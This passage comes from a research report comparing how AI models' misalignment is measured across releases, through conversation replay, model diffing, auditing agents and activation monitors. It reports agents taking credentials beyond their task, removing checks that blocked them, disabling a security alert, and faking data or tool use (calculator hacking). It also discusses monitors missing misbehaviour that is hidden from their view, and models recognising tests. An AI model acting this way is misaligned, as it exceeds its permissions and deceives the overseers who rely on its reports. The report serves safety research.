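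This is encouraging, because correcting software is easier than predicting users' behaviour. It also means that the published forecasts are better evidence about an early version of the tool than about the idea behind it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety document for the next release, gave new forecasts and still warned of "significant biases" in them. One forecast was that about 0.056% of GPT-5.5's replies would break the harassment policy before any other safeguard intervened.

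### Calculator hacking

The strongest argument for replay is that it can find failures nobody has listed, but only one case supports this. GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser tool as a calculator while acting as though it had searched the web. OpenAI calls this "calculator hacking" and classes it as reward hacking. It was the most common misaligned behaviour the study measured in GPT-5.1. A test that only checked the arithmetic would have missed it, since the answer could be correct.

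The behaviour was new in GPT-5.1, so an audit of GPT-5's replies could not have found it. But GPT-5's users had asked the kind of question that triggers it. When Williams and colleagues replayed those conversations through GPT-5.1, the behaviour appeared and the automated audit flagged it. They conclude that a replay before release would have revealed it.

However, the researchers ran this test when OpenAI already knew about calculator hacking. They describe the result as limited evidence because it concerns a single, fairly common failure. Calculator hacking was also the only significant new misalignment they knew of in these ChatGPT releases, so they couldn't test the audit on any others.

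The audit of real conversations after GPT-5.4's release found no new failure mode. A failure that occurs in 1 of every 35,000 replies would occur about 20 times in 700,000 replies, with a 99.5% chance of occurring at least ten times. If the audit always notices a failure that occurs at least ten times, there was probably no new failure mode as frequent as 1 in 35,000. But the researchers assumed the audit was this sensitive and did not measure it.

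OpenAI did run a similar test on the monitor that checks its coding agents. The monitor gives each problem a severity level from 0 to 4, and people mainly review levels 3 and 4. To simulate an unknown failure, OpenAI removed a known one from the monitor's instructions, then gave the monitor examples of it. The monitor still rated 95% of the level 3 examples as level 2 or higher, but fewer than half as level 3. Most of these failures would therefore have been flagged but probably not reviewed. OpenAI says it is adding stages that escalate unusual low-severity cases.

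Estimating the rate of calculator hacking was harder than finding it. The replay predicted that the rate would fall to about a sixth of its GPT-5.2 level in GPT-5.4, but it tripled. A developer who trusted the forecast would have thought the problem was nearly solved. The error, a factor of 21, was the largest in the GPT-5.4 forecasts. Williams and colleagues attribute it mainly to the test environment, which is plausible for a failure that involves misusing a browser.

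### Failures too rare to appear

OpenAI states that, in these experiments, the method can't be expected to measure a failure that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Three of the four samples were about that size. If a failure occurs at exactly that rate, there is a 37% chance that a sample of 200,000 will contain no cases. Finding one case still leaves the rate very uncertain, since it is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 8 million to 1 in 36,000.

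The scorer's errors make rare failures even harder to measure. If a failure occurs once in 200,000 replies and the scorer wrongly flags one reply in 10,000, it would produce about 20 false flags for each real case, and someone would have to read all of them.

A developer can detect rarer failures by replaying more conversations, which takes more computing time but doesn't require anyone to write new tests. However, a run of a million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of including a failure that occurs once in ten million. On a service with a billion messages, that failure would happen about 100 times. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling the conversations most likely to go wrong and correcting the rates afterwards. For catastrophic failures, they recommend ordinary adversarial tests because these create the dangerous situation instead of waiting for it to occur.

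### Replaying the work of agents

An agent's next step depends on files, servers and web pages that may have changed since the original session. Giving the new model access to the live systems is unsafe because it could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes an alternative that takes few resources, called mock replay, in which the new model gets the tool results recorded in the old session. The paper proposes replaying, for example, 50 stored investigations and checking whether the new model makes the same observations and reaches the same verdict. But if the new model tries to run a command that the old one never ran, there is no recorded result to give it.

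Williams and colleagues use another language model to simulate the missing tool results. They tested this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees used GPT-5.4 as a coding agent, with GPT-5.5 as the candidate model. A judge based on GPT-5.4 compared a real session with a simulated one and had to identify the real one. At first, it chose wrongly only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the simulator the original session, the code from that time, a database of past tool results and read-only access to network services. This raised the error rate to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected if the judge could not tell the sessions apart. They had tuned both the simulator and the judge over eight rounds, and a stronger judge might still detect a difference.

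OpenAI used this method before it released GPT-5.5. It found slightly more misbehaviour than in GPT-5.4 in several categories, nearly all of it minor. People who looked at groups of flagged sessions found that GPT-5.5 more often than GPT-5.4 treated existing work as its own, ignored limits on what code it could change, and acted when the user had only asked a question. A list of specific habits like this is more useful to a developer than a change in an average score.

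OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a later comparison of this kind. OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks through GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra received 34 flags at level 3, which covers actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. Sol received 73, and the difference is far too large to be sampling noise. In one flagged case, a user had asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra took a secret token from a running service's settings and used it to read Slack messages. Few people writing a test about notifications would have thought to check for that. Astra was also flagged more often than Sol for searching for credentials, even though its total was lower.

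The monitor that produced these flags reads the model's written reasoning. According to OpenAI, Astra is less likely than Sol to reveal misbehaviour there, so some of the fall in flags could be due to the monitor missing more misbehaviour rather than Astra behaving better. The simulation was also less convincing than the earlier one: the judge chose the simulated session 42.6% of the time. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions. When OpenAI excluded tasks where either model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags.

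These figures can't be compared with those for earlier releases, because OpenAI has since expanded the monitor's list from six kinds of misbehaviour to 11 and sampled different tasks. The share of tasks with a level 3 flag was 0.01% for GPT-5.5 in its own system card and 0.135% for Sol in Astra's, but this thirteenfold difference may not reflect worse behaviour.

### Public conversations as a substitute

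Few people outside an AI company have access to its users' conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tested whether outsiders could use public conversations instead. The researchers used WildChat, a collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 with users who agreed to publication in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They randomly sampled about 100,000 of these conversations and had five newer OpenAI models (o3, GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) rewrite the final reply. They then scored the rewritten replies for 19 failures and compared the rates with those in OpenAI's private data, which they used as the ground truth.

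The replay showed roughly which failures were common and which were rare, even though the conversations were two to three years old, about two-thirds contained no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting. About 95% of the estimates were within a factor of 11 of the true rate, and the true rates spanned four orders of magnitude. GPT-5.1 also showed calculator hacking in the replay at about the same rate as in real use, so quite ordinary questions must be enough to trigger it.

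In a similar test with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues found that estimated failure rates were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private conversations. Comparisons using WildChat were correct about which of two models had the lower rate of a failure 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An outside evaluator could therefore use WildChat to identify a model's problems and estimate roughly how common they are, but not to reliably detect that a failure's rate had doubled since the last version, which behavioural baselines are usually meant to do.

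Outsiders generally can't read a model's full reasoning either. When Sheahan and Carroll repeated the scoring without it, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, although estimates of concealed uncertainty became about three times worse. Errors were a bigger problem for the six failures most connected with agents, such as lying about tools, where they were about 37 times larger than for the rest. WildChat contains little agentic work, and the researchers call for public collections that contain more.

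WildChat also makes it possible to compare models from different companies, which can't share private conversations with one another. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 of its prompts to 15 models from four companies and asked GPT-5.4 to flag any misaligned reply. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tries to provoke serious failures. Ranking these models by flagged replies and by Petri score gave the same order for 53 of 55 pairs. The researchers don't know whether this is because everyday behaviour predicts behaviour under pressure or because Petri's overall scores depend mostly on everyday faults. They also worried that a judge from OpenAI might favour OpenAI's models. A second judge, o3, gave almost the same ranking, but it is also from OpenAI.

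The accuracy figures apply only to OpenAI's models, because only OpenAI's private data were available to check them. WildChat's conversations came from people using ChatGPT, so they may represent OpenAI's users better than those of other companies.

### Missing conversations

Privacy rules limit which conversations a developer can replay. Williams and colleagues used only those from people who had allowed OpenAI to train on their data. They left out business accounts, temporary chats and API requests. For technical reasons, they also left out every conversation with an attached file. A failure that occurs mainly when a model reads a company's documents could therefore be common and still not appear in the replays. Removing personal details can also distort the results. OpenAI thinks this may have made some of GPT-5.5's replies appear to contain fabricated facts when they did not.

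Regenerating a single reply misses anything that develops over a longer exchange. If the candidate slowly encouraged a user to depend on it, each reply might look acceptable, and the test would never show its effect on the user's next message. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates. But those estimates counted failures in individual replies, so they are weak evidence about harm that builds up across a conversation.

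Old conversations are least useful when the new model can do something its predecessor could not. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) says the company paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after employees saw failures that its existing tests had not captured. An earlier model's conversations would contain few tasks of that length, because users had little reason to attempt them. Williams and colleagues studied successive models in one series, and they say their results are not evidence that the method works when abilities change suddenly.

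The fifth step is meant to hold the developer accountable, since a published forecast can turn out to be wrong. GPT-5.4's forecasts were wrong in places, and the researchers published the errors, including a correction that made their own method look worse. But the developer chooses the sample, runs the scorers and holds the conversations that would reveal a mistake. Outsiders can't check the forecast until someone independent has access to those conversations.

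## Searching for differences that no test specifies

Replaying real conversations provides realistic prompts, but a new failure in the replies isn't counted until someone decides to measure it. A test on raw outputs doesn't need a scorer, but it shows only that something has changed. Some researchers therefore want to use the comparison to find what to measure. The comparison would produce a description, such as "the new model claims to have run checks that it never ran", which a person can verify and then turn into a scorer.

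Model diffing searches for differences between models without specifying them in advance. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, compare it to the way programmers review the lines that changed between two versions of a program instead of rereading all of it. Finding what a model does that the last one didn't is a much smaller task than finding what is wrong with it. They suggest, as a hypothetical, that model diffing could have flagged GPT-4o's excessive flattery before the April 2025 update that caused it reached the public. However, a failure that both models share equally will not appear as a difference.

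### From paired answers to hypotheses

The simplest form of model diffing needs only the text of the two models' answers. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, improved an earlier method of this kind. It works as follows:

1. Both models answer the same 1,000 prompts, which the researchers took from WildChat.
2. A third model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads each pair of answers and lists the differences, noting which answer shows each one more strongly.
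3. Software replaces the names "Model A" and "Model B" with a neutral placeholder, so that "A is wordier" and "B is wordier" count as the same kind of difference. It then converts each description into an embedding and groups similar ones into clusters.
4. Gemini summarises each cluster in one testable sentence, for example "provides short and concise answers".
5. The software restores the names and assigns the behaviour to whichever model most of the cluster's differences pointed to. It drops the cluster if that model accounts for less than 65% of them.
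6. Gemini judges each remaining hypothesis on the original answers, and then on answers to 500 prompts that played no part in the search. For each pair, it decides whether the behaviour is stronger in one answer, stronger in the other, or absent.

In the last step, Gemini isn't told which model the hypothesis is about, and the software shuffles the order of the answers. The frequency is the share of answer pairs, across the 500 new prompts, in which Gemini finds a difference of the stated kind. The accuracy is the share of those pairs in which the difference points to the predicted model. Guessing would give an accuracy of 50%.

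### Chance differences among many candidates

The new prompts are essential, because a search for differences will find some even when the model has not changed. Suppose a developer runs the search on two samples from the same model. Gemini has instructions to list differences, so it lists accidental ones. Suppose these form 200 clusters of 20 differences each, and chance alone decides which sample each difference points to. The 65% rule keeps a cluster if at least 13 of its 20 differences point the same way.

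| Check | False hypotheses that pass, on average |
|---|---|
| At least 13 of 20 point the same way in the first answers | 53 of 200 |
| At least 13 of 20 point the predicted way in fresh answers | 7 of those 53 |
| At least 18 of 20 point the predicted way in fresh answers | 0.01 of those 53 |

Retesting the 53 hypotheses on the original answers would expose few of the false ones, because those answers still contain the accidental patterns. Kempf and colleagues therefore treat agreement on the original answers as a consistency check, not as evidence that a hypothesis is true in general. Testing on fresh answers removes most of the false hypotheses, but seven would still pass a lenient check. A Bonferroni correction for 53 hypotheses requires the threshold of 18.

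The developer can also run the search on two samples from the reference model as a null test. If ten hypotheses survive, ten surviving hypotheses about a candidate are weak evidence that it differs from the reference model.

Fresh prompts do not protect against a judge that is consistently wrong. If Gemini misclassifies dry humour as rudeness when it lists the differences, it will probably do the same when it judges them. Kempf and colleagues say that people still have to verify important hypotheses by hand, but there may be far too much text for anyone to read. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes how the evaluation organisation METR investigated the OpenAI agents that had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI models to read the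 transcripts and was still not sure it could trust the models' reports.

### Sparse autoencoders as readers

A second method replaces the open question "How do these answers differ?" with a long list of patterns to count. It passes the answers through a "reader" model and records the reader's activations, the thousands of numbers that represent each token inside it. A single activation rarely has a clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that translates the activations into a larger set of features, of which only a few are active at a time. If x is the list of activations, the autoencoder computes

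f = ReLU(W₁x + b₁) and x̂ = W₂f + b₂,

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the weights W and b so that x̂ is as close as possible to x while most entries of f stay at zero. Many of the resulting features respond to something recognisable, such as legal language or a table.

To compare two models, the researchers count how many of each model's answers activate each feature and select the features with the largest gaps. Gemini labels these features from examples and combines them into hypotheses. Kempf and colleagues used the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 as the reader and modified the earlier method so that the reader also received the prompt. Without the prompt, the reader would process "Yes, you should do it" the same way whether the user had asked about helping a friend or hurting one.

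### How the two methods compared

Kempf and colleagues tested both methods on three pairs of models. The first pair was a small Qwen model and a copy fine-tuned on risky financial advice. The second was a small Gemma model and a copy fine-tuned to assume, without saying so, that the user is a woman. The third was the stable version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and a later preview.

The methods had similar accuracy and frequency on the new prompts, and three other models rated their hypotheses about equally interesting on a scale from 1 to 5. The main difference was in abstraction, which the same models rated from 1 (single words or punctuation) to 5 (a broad habit of behaviour). Hypotheses were consistently more abstract when a language model compared the answers directly. When the preview of Gemini began to use more tables, this method produced the hypothesis that the model "uses tables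 to present organized and structured information", which scored 3.0 for abstraction. The autoencoder method's hypothesis was about more vertical bars and hyphens, and it scored 1.33.

The less abstract description is harder to understand but easier to check, since a short program can count vertical bars without a judge. Kempf and colleagues counted the tables and found them in 0.7% of the stable version's answers and 13.9% of the preview's. The judge had reported a difference in table use in 11.4% of pairs, close to what the count implies.

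For safety, the result on Qwen is more informative than the averages. Both methods found that the fine-tuned copy gave harmful advice, but only the language model method noticed that its answers had shrunk from an average of 496 tokens to 68. Earlier work ranked hypotheses by a single score that equals

frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1).

Three hypotheses from the language model method show what happens to a rare failure in such a ranking:

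| Fine-tuned model's behaviour | Accuracy | Frequency | Single score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen: much shorter answers | 94.2% | 82.6% | 0.73 |
| Gemma: invented facts | 72.0% | 26.5% | 0.12 |
| Qwen: unethical, dangerous or harmful advice | 100% | 3.4% | 0.03 |

Harmful advice comes last, although the judge was right about it every time. Its frequency of 3.4% is only 17 of the 500 pairs, but the judge would be very unlikely to get all 17 right by chance. Kempf and colleagues therefore report accuracy and frequency separately. Harmful advice also received an interestingness rating of 2.67 out of 5, so a developer who read only the hypotheses rated 3 or higher would have skipped it.

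The Gemma test came closest to a search for something hidden, and both methods failed it. They detected shorter answers, repetition and other side effects of the fine-tuning, but not the model's assumption about the user's gender. The researchers investigated and found that few of the prompts gave the model a reason to state the assumption and that none of its answers did, so no comparison of those answers could have revealed it.

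Rare failures pose the same problem. GPT-5.4 misused its browser as a calculator in about 35 of 100,000 replies. A sample of 1,000 replies has a 70% chance of containing no such case, and a single case can't form a cluster. The evidence that model diffing finds unforeseen failures is therefore still limited. In the one test on two versions of a real product, it found undocumented changes in formatting and tone, none of which was a failure. The researchers say the methods are not ready to serve as a safety audit on their own.

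### Crosscoders and BehaviorBox

Someone with access to both models' activations can search for differences that don't show in a particular set of answers. Two models with different designs represent the same concept by different numbers, so their activations can't be compared directly. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that learns a common set of features for both. Each feature i has one vector for model A, dᵢᴬ, and one for model B, dᵢᴮ, and the ratio of their lengths shows where the feature belongs:

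Rᵢ = |dᵢᴬ| / (|dᵢᴬ| + |dᵢᴮ|).

A value near 1 means that the feature belongs to model A alone, and 0.5 means that the models share it equally.

Training pulls features towards a ratio of 0.5, because a feature that helps to reconstruct both models' activations reduces the error more than one that helps with only one. Even the 500 features most specific to Llama 3.1 8B in one comparison had an average ratio of 0.89. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore reserve some features for each model and don't let them help reconstruct the other model's activations. When they compared Llama with Qwen3-8B, this version found a feature in Llama for American exceptionalism and several in Qwen for narratives favourable to the Chinese government. The ordinary crosscoder found only one broad feature for the Chinese narratives.

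They confirmed such features by steering, which means adding or subtracting the feature's vector while the model writes. Steering the Qwen feature turned censorship of topics sensitive in China on and off. This showed that the feature affects the behaviour, which comparing answers cannot show. Many people would have guessed that a Chinese model avoids such topics, so the result was a good check of the method but hardly an unforeseen difference. In another comparison, the method found a mechanism in OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B that makes it refuse to reproduce copyrighted text.

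The reserved features also produce more false alarms. In a simulation with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one model, the new version recovered more of the 102 but wrongly labelled more features as exclusive. Jiralerspong and Bricken accept this because missing a dangerous feature is worse than checking a harmless one. That is reasonable as long as someone has time to check every flagged feature.

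In *BehaviorBox*, Tjuatja and Neubig (2025) compared two models at a time by the probabilities they assigned to each word in about 80 million words of existing text, rather than by their answers or activations. They combined the two models' probabilities for each word with 768 numbers describing its context, then used a sparse autoencoder to find kinds of words that one model predicted better. They counted a kind of word only if the models' probabilities for it typically differed by more than 0.1 or by a factor of more than about 2.7.

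One group that BehaviorBox produced was the conditional "were" in phrases such as "if you were". Another was archaic spelling, which models with 13 billion parameters predicted better than those with 7 billion. Benchmark designers would be unlikely to write a test for either. BehaviorBox also found differences between models whose average performance on the text was nearly the same. The models don't generate text, so random sampling adds no noise. But the method measures how well a model predicts other people's writing, and a model could predict that writing just as well as before while giving worse advice.

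### Starting from users who become unhappy

Two other searches look for failures directly in one model's behaviour. The first, Sheahan's (2026) *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, used reasoning models to search past ChatGPT conversations for users whose mood got worse. The models then assessed whether ChatGPT had caused this, quoted the evidence, and grouped similar cases. Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely as others to contain a violation of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave.

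In one case, a user asked for an Excel macro to delete certain data, but the request could have meant either some cells or whole rows. ChatGPT wrote code that deleted whole rows, with no warning or backup, and the user lost all their data. The code would have looked fine to a judge that saw only the reply. In another case, ChatGPT promised to keep working in the background, which it could not do, and the user waited for hours. In a third, it ended eight replies in a row by asking whether the user wanted it to continue. No single reply was a failure, but the repetition annoyed the user.

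Sheahan also checked whether the method could tell models apart. From the conversations alone, it reproduced differences that users had already noticed, such as GPT-5's less casual tone compared with GPT-4o. Newer judges did better, with GPT-5 finding more of the real problems than o3 or o1 and giving severity ratings closer to those of human experts.

Searching only the conversations in which the user's mood worsens would miss most violations, even if these conversations are twice as likely to contain one. If they make up a tenth of all conversations, for example, they account for only 18% of the conversations with violations. The search is also more likely to miss some kinds of violation than others. A user who enjoys being flattered has no reason to become upset, so the search is poorly suited to the GPT-4o failure that Jiralerspong and Bricken mention. It can also begin only once people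 are using the model.

### Agents that try to provoke failures

An auditing agent is an AI model instructed to make another model misbehave. It doesn't have to wait for users, since it can invent situations and play the user itself, and it can change its approach when an attempt fails. One example is Anthropic's tool Petri, whose rankings Sheahan and Carroll compared with everyday misbehaviour.

OpenAI now uses such agents alongside fixed tests and monitoring. HeadTopics' *OpenAI、AIのアライメントを測る3つの手法を解説 AIがテストを見抜く問題も*, a Japanese summary of OpenAI's account, reports that the agents have found models using someone else's credentials to finish a task, removing checks that blocked their progress, and making up replacement data without telling the user. An ordinary score for completed tasks could have counted all three as successes.

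OpenAI's main caveat is that such audits do not show how often a failure occurs in real use. An auditing agent searches for situations in which a model fails, and its success rate does not measure how often users create those situations. Suppose it provokes each of two failures in 30% of its sessions. The audit would give both the same score, even if one failure needs a situation that arises in one in a thousand conversations and the other needs one that arises in one in ten million.

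The results also depend on the auditors' methods, access and resources, as РБК-Україна's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ* notes in its report on the same account. This makes an audit difficult to use as a baseline. If the developer improves the auditing agent between two releases, the new model may look worse because the agent is more skilful. Even an unchanged agent adapts to each model's answers, so the two models don't face the same prompts. A developer can keep the agent's version, instructions and number of attempts the same for both models and compare how often it succeeds. That comparison shows which model is easier for this agent to provoke.

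In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI also tested each other's public models for misbehaviour of this kind, each using its own misalignment tests. Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) report that in Anthropic's tests, OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as Anthropic's own models or better, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 showed some worrying behaviour, especially in helping with misuse. Anthropic ran the tests in simulations with some of the usual safeguards switched off, so its results, like OpenAI's, don't measure everyday failure rates. An outside tester with different habits may notice what a developer has overlooked, but these tests limited that advantage by concentrating on categories chosen beforehand, such as flattery and self-preservation.

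### Turning a discovery into a fixed test

Once somebody has described a failure, testing for it no longer requires an open-ended search. OpenAI says it often responds to such failures by writing a fixed set of tasks with defined criteria, which it runs on successive models. For example, it created new evaluations after the failures of its long-running model.

An incident inside OpenAI shows what such a test would need. HeadTopics reports that a user told an agent not to send messages to Slack, and the agent decided that this also applied to monitoring notifications and disabled a security alert. The agent stretched an instruction to cover a safeguard, so the tasks should vary the instruction, the safeguard and the software rather than repeat that exact request. As the prime-number test showed, they should also include the opposite case, in which a user with the authority to silence an alert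 clearly asks for it.

The developer has to run the reference model on the new tasks several times and store the results as the baseline. The original incidents can't serve this purpose, because someone selected them for having gone wrong. Suppose the model fails on each of 50 prompts one time in five, and the developer collected one failed reply to each. The collection shows 50 failures in 50 replies, but running the same model once more on each prompt would produce only about ten. Compared with the collection, a candidate that also failed ten times would seem to have fixed most of the problem, even though it had not improved.

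If the old model is no longer available, the developer can apply the new scorer to any outputs it saved from that model. This works only if some of the prompts that produced those outputs could have triggered the failure. Without such outputs, the record starts with the current model, so nobody can tell whether the failure is new.

On a long-running test suite, a new model can score higher than one predecessor and lower than another. On OpenAI's tests of compliance with the Model Spec, GPT-4o scored 72%, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. GPT-5.4 Thinking is far ahead of GPT-4o, but whether its two-point drop from GPT-5 Thinking is a real decline depends on how much an unchanged model's score varies on those tests.

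## Comparing a model's internal states before and after a change

Every method so far except crosscoders relies on the text or probabilities a model produces. Some researchers argue that such methods can miss a change entirely, because training can alter a model without changing its answers under the tested conditions, so they want the baseline to include the model's activations as well. The strongest evidence for this view comes from Kaplan's copy of Qwen3.5-9B trained on medical advice that was three-quarters harmful. The copy looked unharmed as long as it reasoned before answering, but an internal reading associated with power-seeking had moved most of the way to its value in a copy trained only on harmful answers.

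### Finding the direction of a trait

A model processes each token in a series of layers, and researchers can treat its activations at one layer as a point in space. In 2025, Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and others introduced persona vectors, which rely on the finding that a character trait often corresponds to a direction in this space. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), software can extract this direction from just a plain-language description of the trait.

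*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), which applies the method to 53 traits, describes the steps. The researchers instruct a model to show a trait, then instruct it to do the opposite, and collect its responses to the same kinds of question. They average the activations h over each response and then over each set of responses. The persona vector is

v = (average h with the trait) − (average h without the trait).

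Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, use a similar method to follow a model through training. They chose seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (accepting correction), sycophancy and confidence. For each trait, they wrote five instructions that encourage it and five that discourage it, and combined each with 30 questions. This gave 150 sets of activations on each side, which they recorded at the last token of the prompt, just before the model starts to answer. They scale the difference between the two averages to a length of 1:

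d = (h̄⁺ − h̄⁻) / |h̄⁺ − h̄⁻|.

The directions come from the reference model and stay fixed. To measure a candidate, the researchers give both models 115 neutral prompts, such as a question about how neural networks learn or a message from someone who feels lonely. They average each model's activations and calculate

movement = (h̄_candidate − h̄_reference) · d.

Suppose each set of activations had only two numbers, averaging (5, 2) with the trait and (2, −2) without it. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so d is (0.6, 0.8). If the reference model averages (1, 1) on the neutral prompts and the candidate averages (2, 3), the candidate has moved by (1, 2), which is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2 along the trait. A candidate averaging (5, −2) has moved further, by (4, −3), but its movement along the trait is 0.6 × 4 − 0.8 × 3 = 0. Trait directions therefore reveal only changes that lie at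 least partly along them, just as a scored test reveals only changes in the behaviours it scores.

### From seven readings to an alarm

Nghiem and colleagues fine-tuned four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and took readings every ten training steps. They also asked each checkpoint a set of unrelated questions and had GPT-4o judge the answers. They counted a checkpoint as dangerous if GPT-4o judged more than 6% of its answers misaligned. For each model, they trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to estimate the misalignment rate from the seven movements. They built these monitors using four fine-tuning datasets and tested them on three others.

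| Monitor | Dangerous checkpoints missed, of 217 | False alarms, of 251 |
|---|---|---|
| Seven traits, random forest | 4 | 5 |
| Seven traits, linear formula | 36 | 53 |
| One persona vector for "evil", linear formula | 8 | 64 |
| Error on the training examples, random forest | 102 | 40 |

The result depends on which traits are measured. When the researchers replaced the original traits with seven unrelated qualities, such as humour and formality, the random forest missed 37% of the dangerous checkpoints. The near-perfect result in the first row also depends on the random forest, since a simpler formula did much worse with the same seven readings. The 468 checkpoints came from only 36 training runs, so they are not 468 independent tests.

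In the 24 runs that became dangerous, the monitor raised the alarm before the answers crossed the 6% line in four runs, at the same checkpoint in 16 and afterwards in four. These results do not show that activations reveal a problem before answers do, so Nghiem and colleagues recommend the monitor mainly as a low-compute screen for deciding when to run a full behavioural test.

The monitor also needs examples of the kind of failure it is meant to detect. When the researchers removed the three datasets of harmful advice from an expanded training pool, the monitor missed only 7.6% of dangerous checkpoints. When they also removed a dataset about extreme sports, the only one left that had made all four models dangerous, it missed 68%. The monitor could therefore miss a new failure mode even if the model's activations changed a great deal.

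A monitor built for one model may not work for another. The random forest built on the smaller models missed every dangerous checkpoint of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. After the researchers retrained it on that model, it still missed 16.4% of them. Even rewording the instructions that define the traits raised the share of missed checkpoints from 1.8% to 8.8% at the same alarm threshold. A baseline of internal readings therefore has to include those instructions, the layer the readings come from and the alarm threshold.

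### Kaplan's dose series

The models that Nghiem and colleagues tested answer without a separate reasoning stage. Kaplan used their published code on Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason before it answers, and obtained a very different result. He took readings from the copies he had fine-tuned on medical advice. Each copy was trained on a larger share of harmful answers than the last. He calls this share the dose, and each higher dose included all the harmful answers from the lower ones. The table compares each copy with one trained only on correct answers. The last column gives the internal movement as a share of that at the 100% dose.

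| Harmful share of training answers | Self-interest score, reasoning on | Self-interest score, reasoning off | Harmful medical answers, reasoning on | Harmful medical answers, reasoning off | Internal power-seeking reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | 0% | 8% | 20% |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | 0% | 25% | 49% |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | 2% | 42% | 71% |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | 4% | 51% | 94% |
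| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | 7% | 54% | 100% |

With reasoning on, the model appears unaffected by the harmful data until that data makes up nearly the whole training set. Even its medical advice, which it was trained to get wrong, looks almost harmless. With reasoning off, the same copies get steadily worse as the share of harmful data increases, and the internal reading rises too. A developer who tested only the default configuration would have approved the copy trained on 75% harmful data, and an operator who later disabled reasoning would have exposed users to its harmful advice.

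At the 75% dose, the self-interest score with reasoning off had also made 71% of its full movement, the same as the internal reading. Some of that agreement is luck, because when Kaplan measured the same copies without reasoning in two later experiments, he found shifts of 20.9 and 22.9 points at this dose instead of 30.4. These are 53% and 59% of the shifts at the 100% dose in the same experiments. For Llama, which has no reasoning stage, the internal reading had made 94% of its movement at the 75% dose and the self-interest score only 61%, although Kaplan describes both as near their full shift. The two measures rise together, but the internal reading can't predict the behavioural score precisely.

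Kaplan took the internal readings with reasoning switched off. They match the model's behaviour with reasoning off but not with reasoning on. An ordinary behavioural test with reasoning off also revealed the change, so the experiment doesn't show that only activations could reveal it. Kaplan says that an outsider can learn much of what the internal readings show by running that test.

### Why reasoning hides the shift

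Very little reasoning is enough. Kaplan stopped the model's reasoning after a fixed number of tokens and then had it answer:

| Reasoning tokens allowed | Self-interest shift at 75% harmful | Self-interest shift at 100% harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −20.9 | −39.8 |
| 256 | −4.7 | −20.4 |
| 1,024 | −1.7 | −15.6 |
| 4,096 | −4.4 | −16.9 |

At the 75% dose, 256 tokens of reasoning removed about four-fifths of the shift, although the limit usually cut the model off before it had finished.

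One possible explanation is that the training examples, which contained questions and answers but no reasoning, changed the model's direct answers more than its answers after reasoning, until the dose became very high. To test whether any text before the answer would reduce the shift, Kaplan replaced the reasoning with 256 tokens of repeated dots or one repeated sentence. At the 75% dose, the shift was 22.9 points with no reasoning, about 15 with either filler and 4.7 with the model's own reasoning. This is weak support for the explanation, because only one of the four comparisons between filler and no reasoning was statistically significant.

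Reasoning may instead let the model's original safety training influence the answer, which would explain why real reasoning worked better than dots. Both explanations could be true. To help separate them, Kaplan proposes fine-tuning the model on the same answers with reasoning included and checking whether the shift still disappears when the model reasons.

Reasoning may hide some of the differences between models by pushing all their scores towards the top of the scale, but this can't account for the whole effect. Reasoning does raise the score of the copy trained on correct answers, from 84% with no reasoning to 97% with 4,096 tokens. With reasoning off, the 75% dose reduced the odds of an aligned answer from about 7:1 to 1.3:1, a factor of about five. If it had reduced the odds by the same factor with reasoning on, the score would have fallen by about 12 points instead of 1.2.

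Kaplan also checked whether the model reasoned its way to a selfish choice and then gave an acceptable answer. MacDiarmid and others had found this pattern in 40 to 80% of the misaligned responses from a model that had learned to reward hack. In the 75% copy, it appeared in 6 of 349 replies. Small differences mean little because the scorer had been validated on answers and not on reasoning, but there is no sign of widespread concealment.

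All of this comes from one reasoning model with 9 billion parameters. Nobody has shown whether reasoning hides as much in a larger one.

### Readings that move for harmless reasons

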